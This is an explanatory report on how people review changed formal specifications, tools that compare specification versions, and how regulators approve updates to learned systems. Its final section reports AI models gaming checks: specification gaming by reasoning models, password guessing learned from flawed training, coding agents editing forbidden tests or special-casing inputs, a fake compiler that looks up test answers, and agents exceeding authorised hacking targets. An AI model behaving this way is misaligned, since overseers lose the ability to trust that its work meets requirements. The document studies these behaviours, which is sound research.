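Participants first learned the rules and the notation, and practised with feedback. They earned money for each correct answer.

On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33 percent. But half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50 percent.

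Participants leaned towards approval. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right, and by a wider margin, about specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This habit is especially bad for reviewing a weakened requirement, because it still permits all the good behaviour that the old one did, so a reviewer who looks for a good trace will find one.

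Participants saw the formulas raw, as indented English or as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect either, though all the formulas were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

Participants were only very slightly more confident when they were right (effect size 0.09). The 13 participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were highly confident whether they were right or wrong. A manager therefore can't decide which approvals to double-check by asking reviewers how sure they are.

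The task was new to everyone, and little depended on the answers. Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures to professional validation, and a reviewer who has worked on a system for years might do much better. Training is an obvious remedy. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried one form, active learning, which is a standard teaching method, in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. The subtitle suggests that the problem remained.

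### Programmers judging assertions

Professional programmers might do better with logic in a language they use every day. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 people who read Python, two thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions, with a description and code they could assume was correct. Each function came with an assertion, a line of logic that should hold whenever the function returns a result. Language models had written the assertions, and half were wrong.

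Participants recognised 73.9 percent of the correct assertions but only 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Experience with programming, Python or assertions did not predict who would do well.

One function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion did not remove duplicates, so it rejected the right answer whenever a shared number appeared twice in the first list. Only 10 percent of participants noticed the error, while 92 percent recognised the correct assertion for the same function.

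Reviewers took 123 seconds on average when they caught a fault and 97 when they missed one. In a second study, ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud. Many compared the assertion with the description clause by clause, which reveals a missing condition but not one that is subtly wrong. When they rejected an assertion, they had usually worked through an input that broke it, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had, so they had no reason to look for such an input when an assertion seemed right.

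The main study also varied the comment that accompanied each assertion. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, others were too strict, too loose or wrong, and some assertions had none. Comments gave no overall benefit, and even exact ones did not significantly improve accuracy. When a comment left out a condition, people were significantly less accurate than with an exact comment, yet more confident than with no comment. The note that accompanies a revised specification can easily have the same flaw. For example, "Adjusts the response window to current conditions" is true of a deadline that has nearly tripled, but it omits the size of the change.

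Kaufman and Murali counted an assertion as incorrect only if it rejected a correct result, which makes it too strict. Weakened requirements have the opposite fault, so these results should be applied to them with care. The closest the study came to testing for weakness was having programmers rate how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour. Among correct assertions, these ratings had a correlation of 0.18 with the share of deliberately introduced bugs that the assertion could detect. Kaufman and Murali take this as a sign that programmers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones. The correlation is statistically clear, but it is far too low for a team to rely on such ratings to catch a weakened requirement.

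### Misreadings that would hide a weakening

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying LTL after a speaker at a research colloquium made a mistake while introducing the logic and nobody in the audience noticed. In *Little Tricky Logic*, they asked students on an applied logic course and researchers with LTL experience to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

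| Group | Errors when reading LTL | Errors when writing LTL |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The results for reading formulas are much better than those from the capture-the-flag task. But participants in the reading task only had to paraphrase a short formula, whereas a reviewer has to work out every behaviour a formula permits.

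Some common misreadings would hide a revision that weakens the specification. One formula in the study meant "if the red light is on now, it is on three steps later". It had no "always" operator (G) in front, so it applied only to the first step, but several people, including researchers, translated it as if it applied at every step. Such a reader would think that deleting the G from the front of a braking rule changed nothing, when the car would then have to brake only for a pedestrian who was there at the start.

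People also misread "until". The formula "A until B" requires B to happen eventually, but half of the 2021 students thought that A could continue forever without B. A reviewer who believed this would see no harm in replacing "until" with the weaker operator that does allow A to continue forever.

People who write formulas make the same mistakes. In *Right or Wrong*, Jovanovic and Sullivan (2024) examined more than 93,000 attempts at exercises in Alloy, a language for modelling software designs. About 15 percent of the attempts that used temporal logic were too permissive. In one, a learner tried to state that a protected file never goes into the trash but omitted "always", so the rule covered only the first moment.

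### Where readers did well

Some experiments have gone better. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a tool for finding video clips of a trained agent driving on a simulated highway. Users choose a starting situation, a final situation and a constraint from menus, and the program turns these choices into a temporal formula. A typical query is for clips where the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and finishes in lane 4. Forty people from the general public had about ten minutes of training, then matched queries with clips or descriptions, choosing from four options. About 90 percent answered correctly on four of the six questions, and the group did better than chance on the other two.

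The menus limited people to a small part of the logic, which must have helped. The training must have helped too, because nobody could continue without passing the quizzes, and participants could keep trying queries while they answered. But the task probably mattered most. A query asks for a clip that fits, so looking for one good example is the right method, whereas it misled the people judging capture the flag. One of the four options was also always right, so nobody had to conclude that a plausible formula was wrong. Constraints were one of the two main sources of error, and people who did not understand them mostly ignored them. Constraints can govern the whole clip, so they come closest to a safety rule.

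A better counterexample comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), a set of programming problems with formal specifications. A reviewer checked 300 problems against their descriptions without AI help, using questions from a list of acceptance criteria. Together, this review and a separate effort to prove the programs correct found errors in 22 problems, 21 of which the review caught. In nine cases, someone had already completed a proof about the wrong specification. The true detection rate may be lower than 21 in 22, since errors that both methods missed aren't counted. Still, this reviewer had specific questions to answer and was looking for faults, while Kaufman and Murali's programmers gave a general verdict. Siu and colleagues similarly suspect that practice in finding broken rules, as auditors have, would help reviewers more than practice in writing rules.

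### Finding out what changed

None of these experiments gave people an old and a new version of a specification and asked what had changed. A text comparison shows that a 3 has become an 8, but the reader still has to work out whether the change weakens the rule, which depends on where the number appears. Specialists can get this wrong in their own work. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel reported that their repair of the mine pump specification preserved the original guarantees, although the repair had added an exception to the methane rule.

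A program can reliably determine how two versions of a specification compare for many formulas. *A Manifesto for Semantic Model Differencing* (Maoz, Ringert and Rumpe, 2014) describes a command that compares two versions of a software model and reports whether they are equivalent, one is stricter than the other, or they are incomparable. It can also produce examples that only one version allows. In one case from the paper, engineers corrected a diagram of a company's staff so that managers counted as employees and nobody had more than two tasks. One example confirmed that the limit on tasks now worked. Another showed that the new diagram let managers manage themselves, so the engineers might need to ask an expert whether it should.

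Luckcuck, Farrell and Sheridan (2022), in *Why just FRET when you can Refactor?*, compared the requirements for an aircraft engine controller before and after a revision. They had written the requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that translates structured English into temporal logic. Nine definitions appeared a total of 132 times across the requirements, so changing one definition meant editing many requirements and possibly missing some. The team moved each definition into its own requirement, intending to leave the meaning unchanged, and then used a program called Spot to compare the old and new formulas.

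Of the 30 requirements, 24 were equivalent to their old versions. The other six were stronger, because each now contained the full definition of the controller's objectives instead of only part of it. The reorganisation therefore weakened none of the formulas, and a reviewer could concentrate on those six.

Luckcuck and colleagues had to replace detailed conditions with true-or-false variables before Spot could process the formulas. If "the reading is more than R above normal" becomes the letter p in both versions, the comparison won't show a change to R. Revisions after drift often change only a number, so a team needs a solver that can handle numbers and clock time. Any comparison of formulas will also miss redefined terms and easier tests.

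Translating the new formula back into English can also expose a change. *claimcheck* (2026) describes a tool in which one language model translates a formal specification without seeing the original requirement, and a second model decides whether the translation and the requirement guarantee the same thing. The requirement is hidden from the first model because it might otherwise write down the intended meaning instead of what the formula means. Letting the second model also see the formal text lowered its score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, though the benefit of the procedure shrank with stronger models. If the formula set an 8-second deadline, the first model would write "within 8 seconds", and the second could compare this with the 3 seconds originally requested. Since exact comments did not help Kaufman and Murali's programmers, it may be better to use the translation for this automatic check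 than to give it to a reviewer.

### One trace in place of two formulas

Even a correct verdict of "weaker" doesn't tell the reviewer whether the change matters. A distinguishing trace, which one version allows and the other forbids, makes the change concrete. Take the delivery robot that travels at 1.5 m/s, and suppose that its rule has been

G ( person in path → F[0,3] stopped )

and that someone proposes changing the 3 to an 8. To find a trace that only the new version allows, a solver looks for one that satisfies

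G ( person in path → F[0,8] stopped ) ∧ F ( person in path ∧ G[0,3] not stopped )

The left half is the new rule. The right half requires a violation of the old rule: at some moment a person is in the path and the robot keeps moving for the next 3 seconds. In the simplest solutions, a person steps out at time 0, and the robot stops more than 3 but at most 8 seconds later and stays stopped. No trace is allowed only by the old rule, so the new rule is strictly weaker.

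| Robot stops after | Distance covered at full speed | 3-second rule | 8-second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 3 m | Passes | Passes |
| 4 s | 6 m | Fails | Passes |
| 8 s | 12 m | Fails | Passes |
| 9 s | 13.5 m | Fails | Fails |

Both the 4-second and the 8-second stops distinguish the two rules, but the 4-second stop makes the revision look like only one extra second. It is also the shortest example in whole seconds, and Maoz and colleagues search for the shortest examples when they work with workflow diagrams. A reviewer should also see the most extreme trace that the new rule permits, in which the robot travels 12 metres before it stops. A solver can find it by searching the permitted traces for the one that breaks the old rule by the largest margin.

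Neither formula includes how far away the person is, so the solver will not supply that distance and an engineer has to add it. If the person steps out 5 metres ahead, as in the earlier example, the robot hits them in both distinguishing traces. Anyone can judge whether that is acceptable, even without knowing any logic.

The same search would have exposed the exception in the mine pump repair. It could have returned a trace with methane at one step and methane, high water and a running pump at the next.

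There isn't much evidence yet on how well people use such traces. Jovanovic and Sullivan cite a study in which both novice and expert users of Alloy struggled to correct a faulty formula after seeing a scenario it wrongly produced. A reviewer has the easier job of deciding whether the scenario is acceptable, and can leave the correction to someone else.

### Asking about behaviour

A program can also ask the reviewer a series of such questions and infer the formula from the answers. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a learner that keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the answers so far. It picks two that classify some trace differently, asks the user whether that trace is acceptable, and deletes every formula that doesn't match the answer. It stops when every remaining formula is equivalent to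 its current guess.

In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. At one point the learner's guess required only that some delivery follow every pickup. The user was shown a trace with two pickups in a row and then a delivery, and rejected it, which ruled out the guess. The learner reached the right formula after 16 labelled traces and one hint in ordinary language, or after 20 traces without the hint.

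In tests on 36 target formulas, the learner always found a formula equivalent to the target when it compared its guess with all the remaining candidates. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when traces could contain any sequence of events, and 12.5 when they had to be possible in a simulated environment. Both averages include the ten labels it requested before its first guess.

For a proposed change to a deadline, the list is much shorter. If the candidates for the delivery robot are the whole numbers from 3 to 8 seconds, the program needs at most three questions to identify the deadline the reviewer wants. It might ask first about a robot that stops after 6 seconds. If the reviewer rejects that, the program asks about 4 seconds, and a second rejection leaves only the original deadline. With other answers, the reviewer might end up with 5 seconds, which nobody had proposed.

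The user in these tests was a program that never made a mistake, and Roy and Huang leave human users and wrong labels to future work. This is a serious gap because a single wrong label permanently deletes the correct formula from the list. If a person mislabels one trace in 20, the chance of at least one mistake in 16 labels is about 56 percent. Asking some questions twice would catch careless errors but wouldn't correct a general tendency to approve, which may affect judgements about traces as well as formulas. Siu and colleagues recommend asking people which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a particular one is. This could also work for behaviour. A reviewer who sees the robot stop after 3 seconds in one clip and after 8 in another has to choose between them instead of just saying yes.

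### What a signature certifies

The programmers accepted 73.9 percent of correct assertions and 51.0 percent of incorrect ones, which gives a rough idea of how reliable an unaided approval is. If reviewers of revised specifications did the same, and half of the revisions they received were faulty, 41 percent of the revisions they approved would be faulty. Requiring a second approval would reduce this to 32 percent if the two reviewers made mistakes independently, but they probably wouldn't, because people tend to miss the same faults. Nine in ten programmers accepted the incorrect assertion about shared numbers, so most pairs of reviewers would both have accepted it.

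Those figures come from a different task, so a team would do better to measure its own reviewers. It could mix a few revisions with known faults into the ones it sends for approval and count how many of the faulty ones the reviewers approve.

A signature establishes who accepted the revision and when, which matters for accountability and may be legally required. A signature under a formula alone is weak evidence that the signer knew what the formula permits. The evidence is much stronger if the signature is under a sentence such as "the robot may travel 12 metres before it stops for a person", together with the traces that the signer saw and the answers they gave. Even then, it is evidence only about the behaviour that someone thought to show them. It also doesn't establish that the robot meets the new rule, or that its detector will still recognise the same people next year.

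## How regulators approve changes to learned systems

A company can often decide who must sign off on a revised specification, but makers of medical devices, aircraft and cars also need outside approval for some changes. In the United States, a manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a major change to a medical device's intended use, or a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a network can easily count as the latter, so a manufacturer that retrained every few months might have to apply each time.

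Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and FDA reviews this plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency expects, and the 2025 document of the same title is the reissued final version. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same basic arrangement in the reissue. FDA's recommendations are not binding, although the underlying law is. In May 2026, FDA cleared a program for breast cancer prognosis together with such a plan.

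### What a manufacturer writes in advance

A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should reach. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer sets before it has any results.
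- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

One of the agency's hypothetical examples is a program that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the false alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the program detects, must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. If the original detects 95 percent and the margin is 2 percentage points, the manufacturer has to show statistically that the new version detects more than 93 percent.

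The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original limits the total decline in performance across versions, which protects against the "bio-creep" that Feng and colleagues simulated.

If an update misses its criteria, the protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and not releasing the update. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as someone loading the wrong files. The investigation has to find a real cause, not just a disappointing result, because a mediocre model may pass by luck if it is tested several times.

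The plan can also cover updates that software makes automatically. For these, FDA suggests limiting the range of permitted updates, much as the designer in Lanotte's work sets the range within which an AI may move a deadline.

### Changes that need a new application

The rules distinguish a changed model from a changed requirement, though not in those words. A manufacturer can replace the model under the plan if the new one passes the agreed tests. Changing the tests means changing the plan, which the agency expects will generally require a new application. The planned changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

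In another of FDA's examples, the manufacturer of the intensive care program retrains it and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. Sensitivity and false alarms are no worse, but the manufacturer needs a new authorization to advertise the prediction, because the plan included no way to test it. The prediction is a new claim about what the device does, so it needs its own criteria.

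In the second example, a program recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows retraining for a particular group of patients. The manufacturer retrains the program for that group but has to use a different reference standard, meaning a different way of establishing the correct answers. The manufacturer must apply again even though the change was on the list. This rule is sensible because anyone who can redefine the correct answers can make a model pass without changing the pass mark.

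If a manufacturer departs from its plan, selling the device could be unlawful, and the agency can seek a seizure or an injunction.

When a manufacturer asks to revise a plan, FDA recommends that it send a summary of the changes and, where practicable, a marked-up copy of the plan. The marked-up copy can show that a margin went from 2 points to 5, but not how many more patients the device will miss. The reviewer should also ask whether an update recently failed under the old margin.

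### A plan for heart scans

Cardiac Guidance, made by Caption Health, helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. It rates the image as the user scans, advises how to move the probe, and records a clip automatically when it predicts that the quality is good enough for diagnosis. In January 2025, FDA (2025) cleared an updated plan for it. The public summary lists these changes:

| Planned change | Required tests |
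|---|---|
| Retrain or modify the core algorithms | Repeat the technical tests and the test of the whole system |
| Adjust thresholds, averaging or refresh rate | Repeat the relevant technical tests and the whole-system test |
| Guide users to additional views of the heart | Technical tests and two whole-system tests, including usability |
| Add new kinds of advice, such as on breathing | Relevant technical tests and two whole-system tests, including usability |
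| Support other screen sizes or change the interface | Relevant technical tests and a whole-system test, including usability |

In every case the updated software must meet "pre-defined acceptance criteria". The second row resembles the braking example, where a detection distance could change as long as the car still stopped in time. Caption Health can change a threshold inside the program, but the whole system must still meet the criteria. Outsiders can't judge how demanding the criteria are because the summary doesn't give the scores required to pass. The agency lets manufacturers keep trade secrets out of public documents.

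The third row is harder to reconcile with the rest of the document. The device's indications for use, the official statement of its purpose, name ten specific views of the heart. According to the summary, every change will stay within those indications, yet the plan allows guidance for additional views. These may be variants of the ten, since the summary uses the term "subset views", but it doesn't list them.

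For another device, ArteraAI Prostate, FDA wrote the flexibility into the indications for use. The device analyzes scanned tissue from men with prostate cancer. FDA authorized it for use with named scanners and with any other cleared scanner that has been assessed under the plan. New scanners can therefore be added without changing the official wording. This widens the conditions of use, as adding new roads widens a car's operational design domain (ODD).

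The only purpose of the application for Cardiac Guidance was to change the plan. This second update to the original plan added views, support for mobile screens and two new tests, one of them with non-expert users.

### An update tested on old scans

A plan can also lock in a weak test. The program Fibresolve examines chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for its manufacturer, describe an update made under a plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on version 1 when these are missing.

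The thresholds were a sensitivity above 30 percent and a specificity above 80 percent, where specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the program does not flag. Version 2 also had to be no more than 10 points worse than version 1 on either measure. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 of the 217 without it, compared with 29. Version 2 passed, although the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

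Using the same patients makes the comparison efficient, because any difference in the results must come from the software. But those patients were scanned between 2005 and 2018. FDA reviewers had already warned in *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the agency's summary of its decision on version 1, that results on these scans might not hold for modern equipment. They added that diagnostic practice had changed a good deal since, so the recorded diagnoses might not match those doctors would make today. FDA required the manufacturer to run another study on modern scans after the device went on sale.

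The update therefore passed a test that could not detect drift. If newer scanners had made both versions much less accurate, the comparison on old scans would have given the same result. The change in diagnostic practice is a harder problem because it can change which label is correct for a given scan. A model that agrees better with the old diagnoses might then agree less well with current ones.

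The overall result also includes scans that the device isn't meant to read. Its label restricts it to scans in slices of 3 millimetres or less, which only 137 of the 300 patients had. Among these patients, version 2's specificity was 84.5 percent, compared with 88.0 percent overall, and the lower bound of the confidence interval was 76 percent, below the threshold. Version 1 had the same weakness. FDA had also objected to the original study's endpoints, because the study compared sensitivity with a panel of experts but specificity with a fixed number, which favoured the device on both measures. According to Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, the plan required the update to meet the endpoints already set for the original device.

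The evidence still suggests that version 2 is slightly better than version 1, and the test was adequate for deciding which version to sell. The separate study is meant to determine whether either version still works well enough on today's patients, which the test was not designed to do.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Before selling a system for such a use, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

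The Act treats a changed system and a changed purpose as separate triggers. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this record must be. A provider might write "periodic retraining to maintain accuracy" and argue that this covers nearly any later change. The FDA's requirement that planned changes be specific and each tied to a test is a better model.

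Who checks the record depends on the product. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider does the assessment itself, so it can both define the permitted changes and decide whether an update falls within them. Many medical devices also need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to inspect them.

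These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the rule on substantial modification does not yet bind makers of medical devices in December 2026. They must still follow the EU's medical device law, which has its own rules on significant changes. A proposed reform of that law would add change control plans, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

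### Aircraft and cars

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, which have their own approval systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024. It is guidance, not law, and covers only models that stop learning before approval. An applicant defines the conditions under which the whole system will operate, then a separate operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component, and traces one to the other. If the environment later drifts, for example because a route becomes foggier, an engineer can use this link to find which limits on the network depended on clear air. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on formal rules based on this work.

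Since the model is frozen, any retrained version is a change to the aircraft's design. European aviation law classifies such changes as minor or major by their effect on airworthiness. A minor change has no appreciable effect, and a design organisation that EASA has approved can sign it off itself. EASA has to approve major changes. Because the classification depends on effect, even a small adjustment to a network that helps land the aircraft could be major.

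The global rules for cars that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 come in two forms. One is a UN regulation for countries where a government authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Such a regulation takes effect no sooner than six months after governments receive notice of it, so this one was not yet in force in early December 2026. The other form is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and it is not binding until a country writes it into national law.

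The manufacturer describes the operational design domain (ODD) and makes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe within the ODD. Under the type-approval system, manufacturers generally have to notify the authority when they modify an approved type, and the authority decides whether new tests are needed. An existing UN regulation on software updates requires the manufacturer to assess whether each update affects anything the authority approved. Extending a car's ODD to icy roads would clearly affect what was approved, because the safety case assumed a shorter stopping distance.

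The required in-service monitoring provides the evidence that conditions have changed, and it involves more than checking sensor readings against the ODD. Monitoring can lead to a repair or a narrower ODD, but manufacturers can't relax the rules based on what they find. Governments do that, as in 2022, when they amended the UN regulation on automated lane keeping to raise its speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h.

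### Criteria and signatures compared

| System | Who sets the acceptance criteria? | Can they change after results are in? | Who signs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer proposes them and FDA authorizes them | Generally only through a new application | FDA for the plan, the manufacturer for each update |
| EU AI Act | The provider, within the Act's general requirements | Unclear, because the Act doesn't fix how detailed the advance record must be | The provider, plus a notified body for some products |
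| EU aviation rules | The applicant proposes them and EASA agrees | Only with EASA's agreement | EASA for major changes, an approved design organisation for minor ones |
| UN vehicle rules | Governments set general requirements and the manufacturer argues how it meets them | Governments can amend the general ones, and the authority reviews changes that affect its approval | The approval authority, or the manufacturer where it certifies its own vehicles |

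In all four systems the manufacturer drafts most of the detailed criteria, because it knows the product best. The regulator protects itself by reviewing them before the results arrive, but its reviewers can make the same errors as anyone else reading a specification. FDA's system is the strictest about timing. A manufacturer can still lower a pass mark after a failure, but only if it asks openly and an official agrees.

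### The case for approving changes in advance

The usual argument for such plans is speed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, warns that without them, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements that would help patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that under the older system an improvement could take years to reach clinics. They have an interest in the answer. The official review is also only part of the wait. The FDA took about four and a half months to review the breast cancer program, not counting the time the manufacturer spent preparing its application.

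*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that the cost of repeated assessments often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes, even though patients and clinical practice do. A rule that makes every update expensive can therefore leave an increasingly inaccurate model in use, without anyone having to seek approval for the decline.

Advance approval is also more predictable. The manufacturer knows what result it needs before paying for a study. The regulator knows that nobody chose the pass mark to suit the result, an assurance that would be worth having even if plans saved no time.

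### Changes that nobody foresaw

The main objection is that a plan covers only changes the applicant could anticipate when applying. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* adds that anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative devices. Drift makes the problem worse, because a team most needs to respond to the shifts it did not expect.

The objection holds for some kinds of drift but not others. A plan has to specify how the manufacturer will respond to a change, but it doesn't have to predict the cause. If a hospital's patients become older, or a new scanner produces grainier images, the manufacturer may be able to retrain on recent data and apply the original criteria. FDA suggests that a plan name data drift as a trigger for retraining, and that newer data supplement or replace older data so that tests reflect current patients. Fibresolve's update shows what a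 plan can miss if the test set stays the same.

Retraining doesn't help when the correct answer or the device's purpose has changed. If doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, the old labels are wrong, and so are any criteria based on them. If a hospital wants early warnings instead of alarms, no test in the plan measures what the hospital now needs. In both cases the manufacturer has to apply again, as it should, because the decision is about what the device ought to do.

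A manufacturer can't list an unforeseen change in its plan, but the plan can specify what happens between discovering the problem and getting approval for a solution. FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether they need a way to return devices to a previous version. Going back works if the latest update caused the problem. If the operating environment has changed, the previous version is probably out of date too, and it may be safer to restrict the device's use or switch it off until a new requirement is approved.

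## Weakening requirements so that a system passes

When an update fails its test, the manufacturer can improve the update or ask for a lower pass mark. A lower mark is sometimes right, for instance when the old one depended on conditions that no longer exist. But there is a general argument for treating such requests with suspicion:

1. Passing brings rewards, such as a sale, a launch or a higher score in training.
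2. The cheapest way to get rid of a violation is often to permit it.
3. Whoever needs the system to pass can influence the requirement.
4. Reviewers often fail to notice that a requirement has become weaker.
5. Requirements therefore drift towards whatever the system already does.

The conclusion describes a tendency, which an organisation can resist by making any of the first four statements false, so checking how firmly each one holds is useful.

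### Rewards for passing

Companies gain when their products pass, and an AI that proposes revisions may have been rewarded in training for passing checks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its user wouldn't want. In one, a sales assistant is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by recording an invalid sale.

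They compared four pairs of open models, such as DeepSeek V3 and R1, where the second model was made by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model exploited the settings 32 to 170 percent more often than the first, depending on the pair. The average increase was 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on the others. Part of the increase comes from a difference in ability, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. All the major commercial models they tested also cheated in most of the settings, Grok 4 most often and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 least often.

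Developers can create such rewards by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that a few training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, so guessing passwords earned a reward. The behavior carried over to a later test without this flaw, in which every Anthropic model guessed at passwords in every run. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training.

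### The cheapest repair

On the icy road, lowering the detection requirement takes one edit, while improving the network may take months. Weakening the requirement is also the easier route when a language model has to prove its own code correct. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The easiest way to succeed is to replace the specified condition with "true", which every program meets. The researchers therefore blocked the models from editing the specifications and searched the answers for other ways around the checker.

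Manual inspection of a sample of successful answers found no further cheating, but about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak. Some had lost conditions when a language model translated them from another programming language, and others were incomplete in the original source. Where a weak specification allowed a trivial program, the models sometimes wrote one. A requirement can therefore become weaker without anyone intending it, and the system may still exploit the weakness.

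*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct code by themselves, pass tests that contradict their instructions. The researchers took tasks from two standard collections and altered the tests, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3, so that a program could pass only by departing from the task's written description. They told the agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

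ImpossibleBench tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba on coding tasks whose tests had been changed so that a model could pass only by violating the task's instructions. On SWE-bench, a collection of real repairs to large programs, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks when one expected answer in the tests was altered. When the tests contradicted each other instead, GPT-5 passed 54 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 percent. On short contest problems with one altered answer, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade, and others wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

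An agent can also leave the check alone and build something that does little more than pass it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write 30 programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of each feature separately, but not the hidden tests, which used the same features together. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Across all agents, the larger gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points with every tenfold increase in program length. Longer search didn't reliably close these gaps.

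Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. An agent that honestly tries to make the features work together and fails will also leave a gap, and weaker models had larger gaps, as lack of skill would predict. But at least one case was hard to excuse, because the agent had written a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored answers to the test inputs.

Newer models appear to cheat less, at least in their developers' own tests. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card from April 2026, lists cheating rates of 45 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5 percent for Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems. Telling the models not to cheat lowered these rates to 37.5 and 20 percent. By September, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5.1 cheated in training tasks "at or near the lowest rates of any recent model".

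OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also from September, describes difficult or impossible hacking tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. These tasks measure whether a model stays within bounds, which is related to whether it passes honestly but isn't the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

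### Control over the requirement

The agents in ImpossibleBench could cheat partly because they had full access to the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests prevented most of that decline, though agents could still write special cases.

Letting agents flag a task for a human and stop also helped, cutting GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tests from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. On contest problems with contradictory tests, stricter instructions alone cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 percent. Designers can therefore do a lot to keep an agent that has to pass a check from also controlling it.

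A company that writes its own requirements can also weaken them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic updated it on 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under a set of safeguards called ASL-3. The earlier version required the company to prevent employees from stealing the model, except for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version made an exception for "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". Either condition was now enough, so the requirement became weaker.

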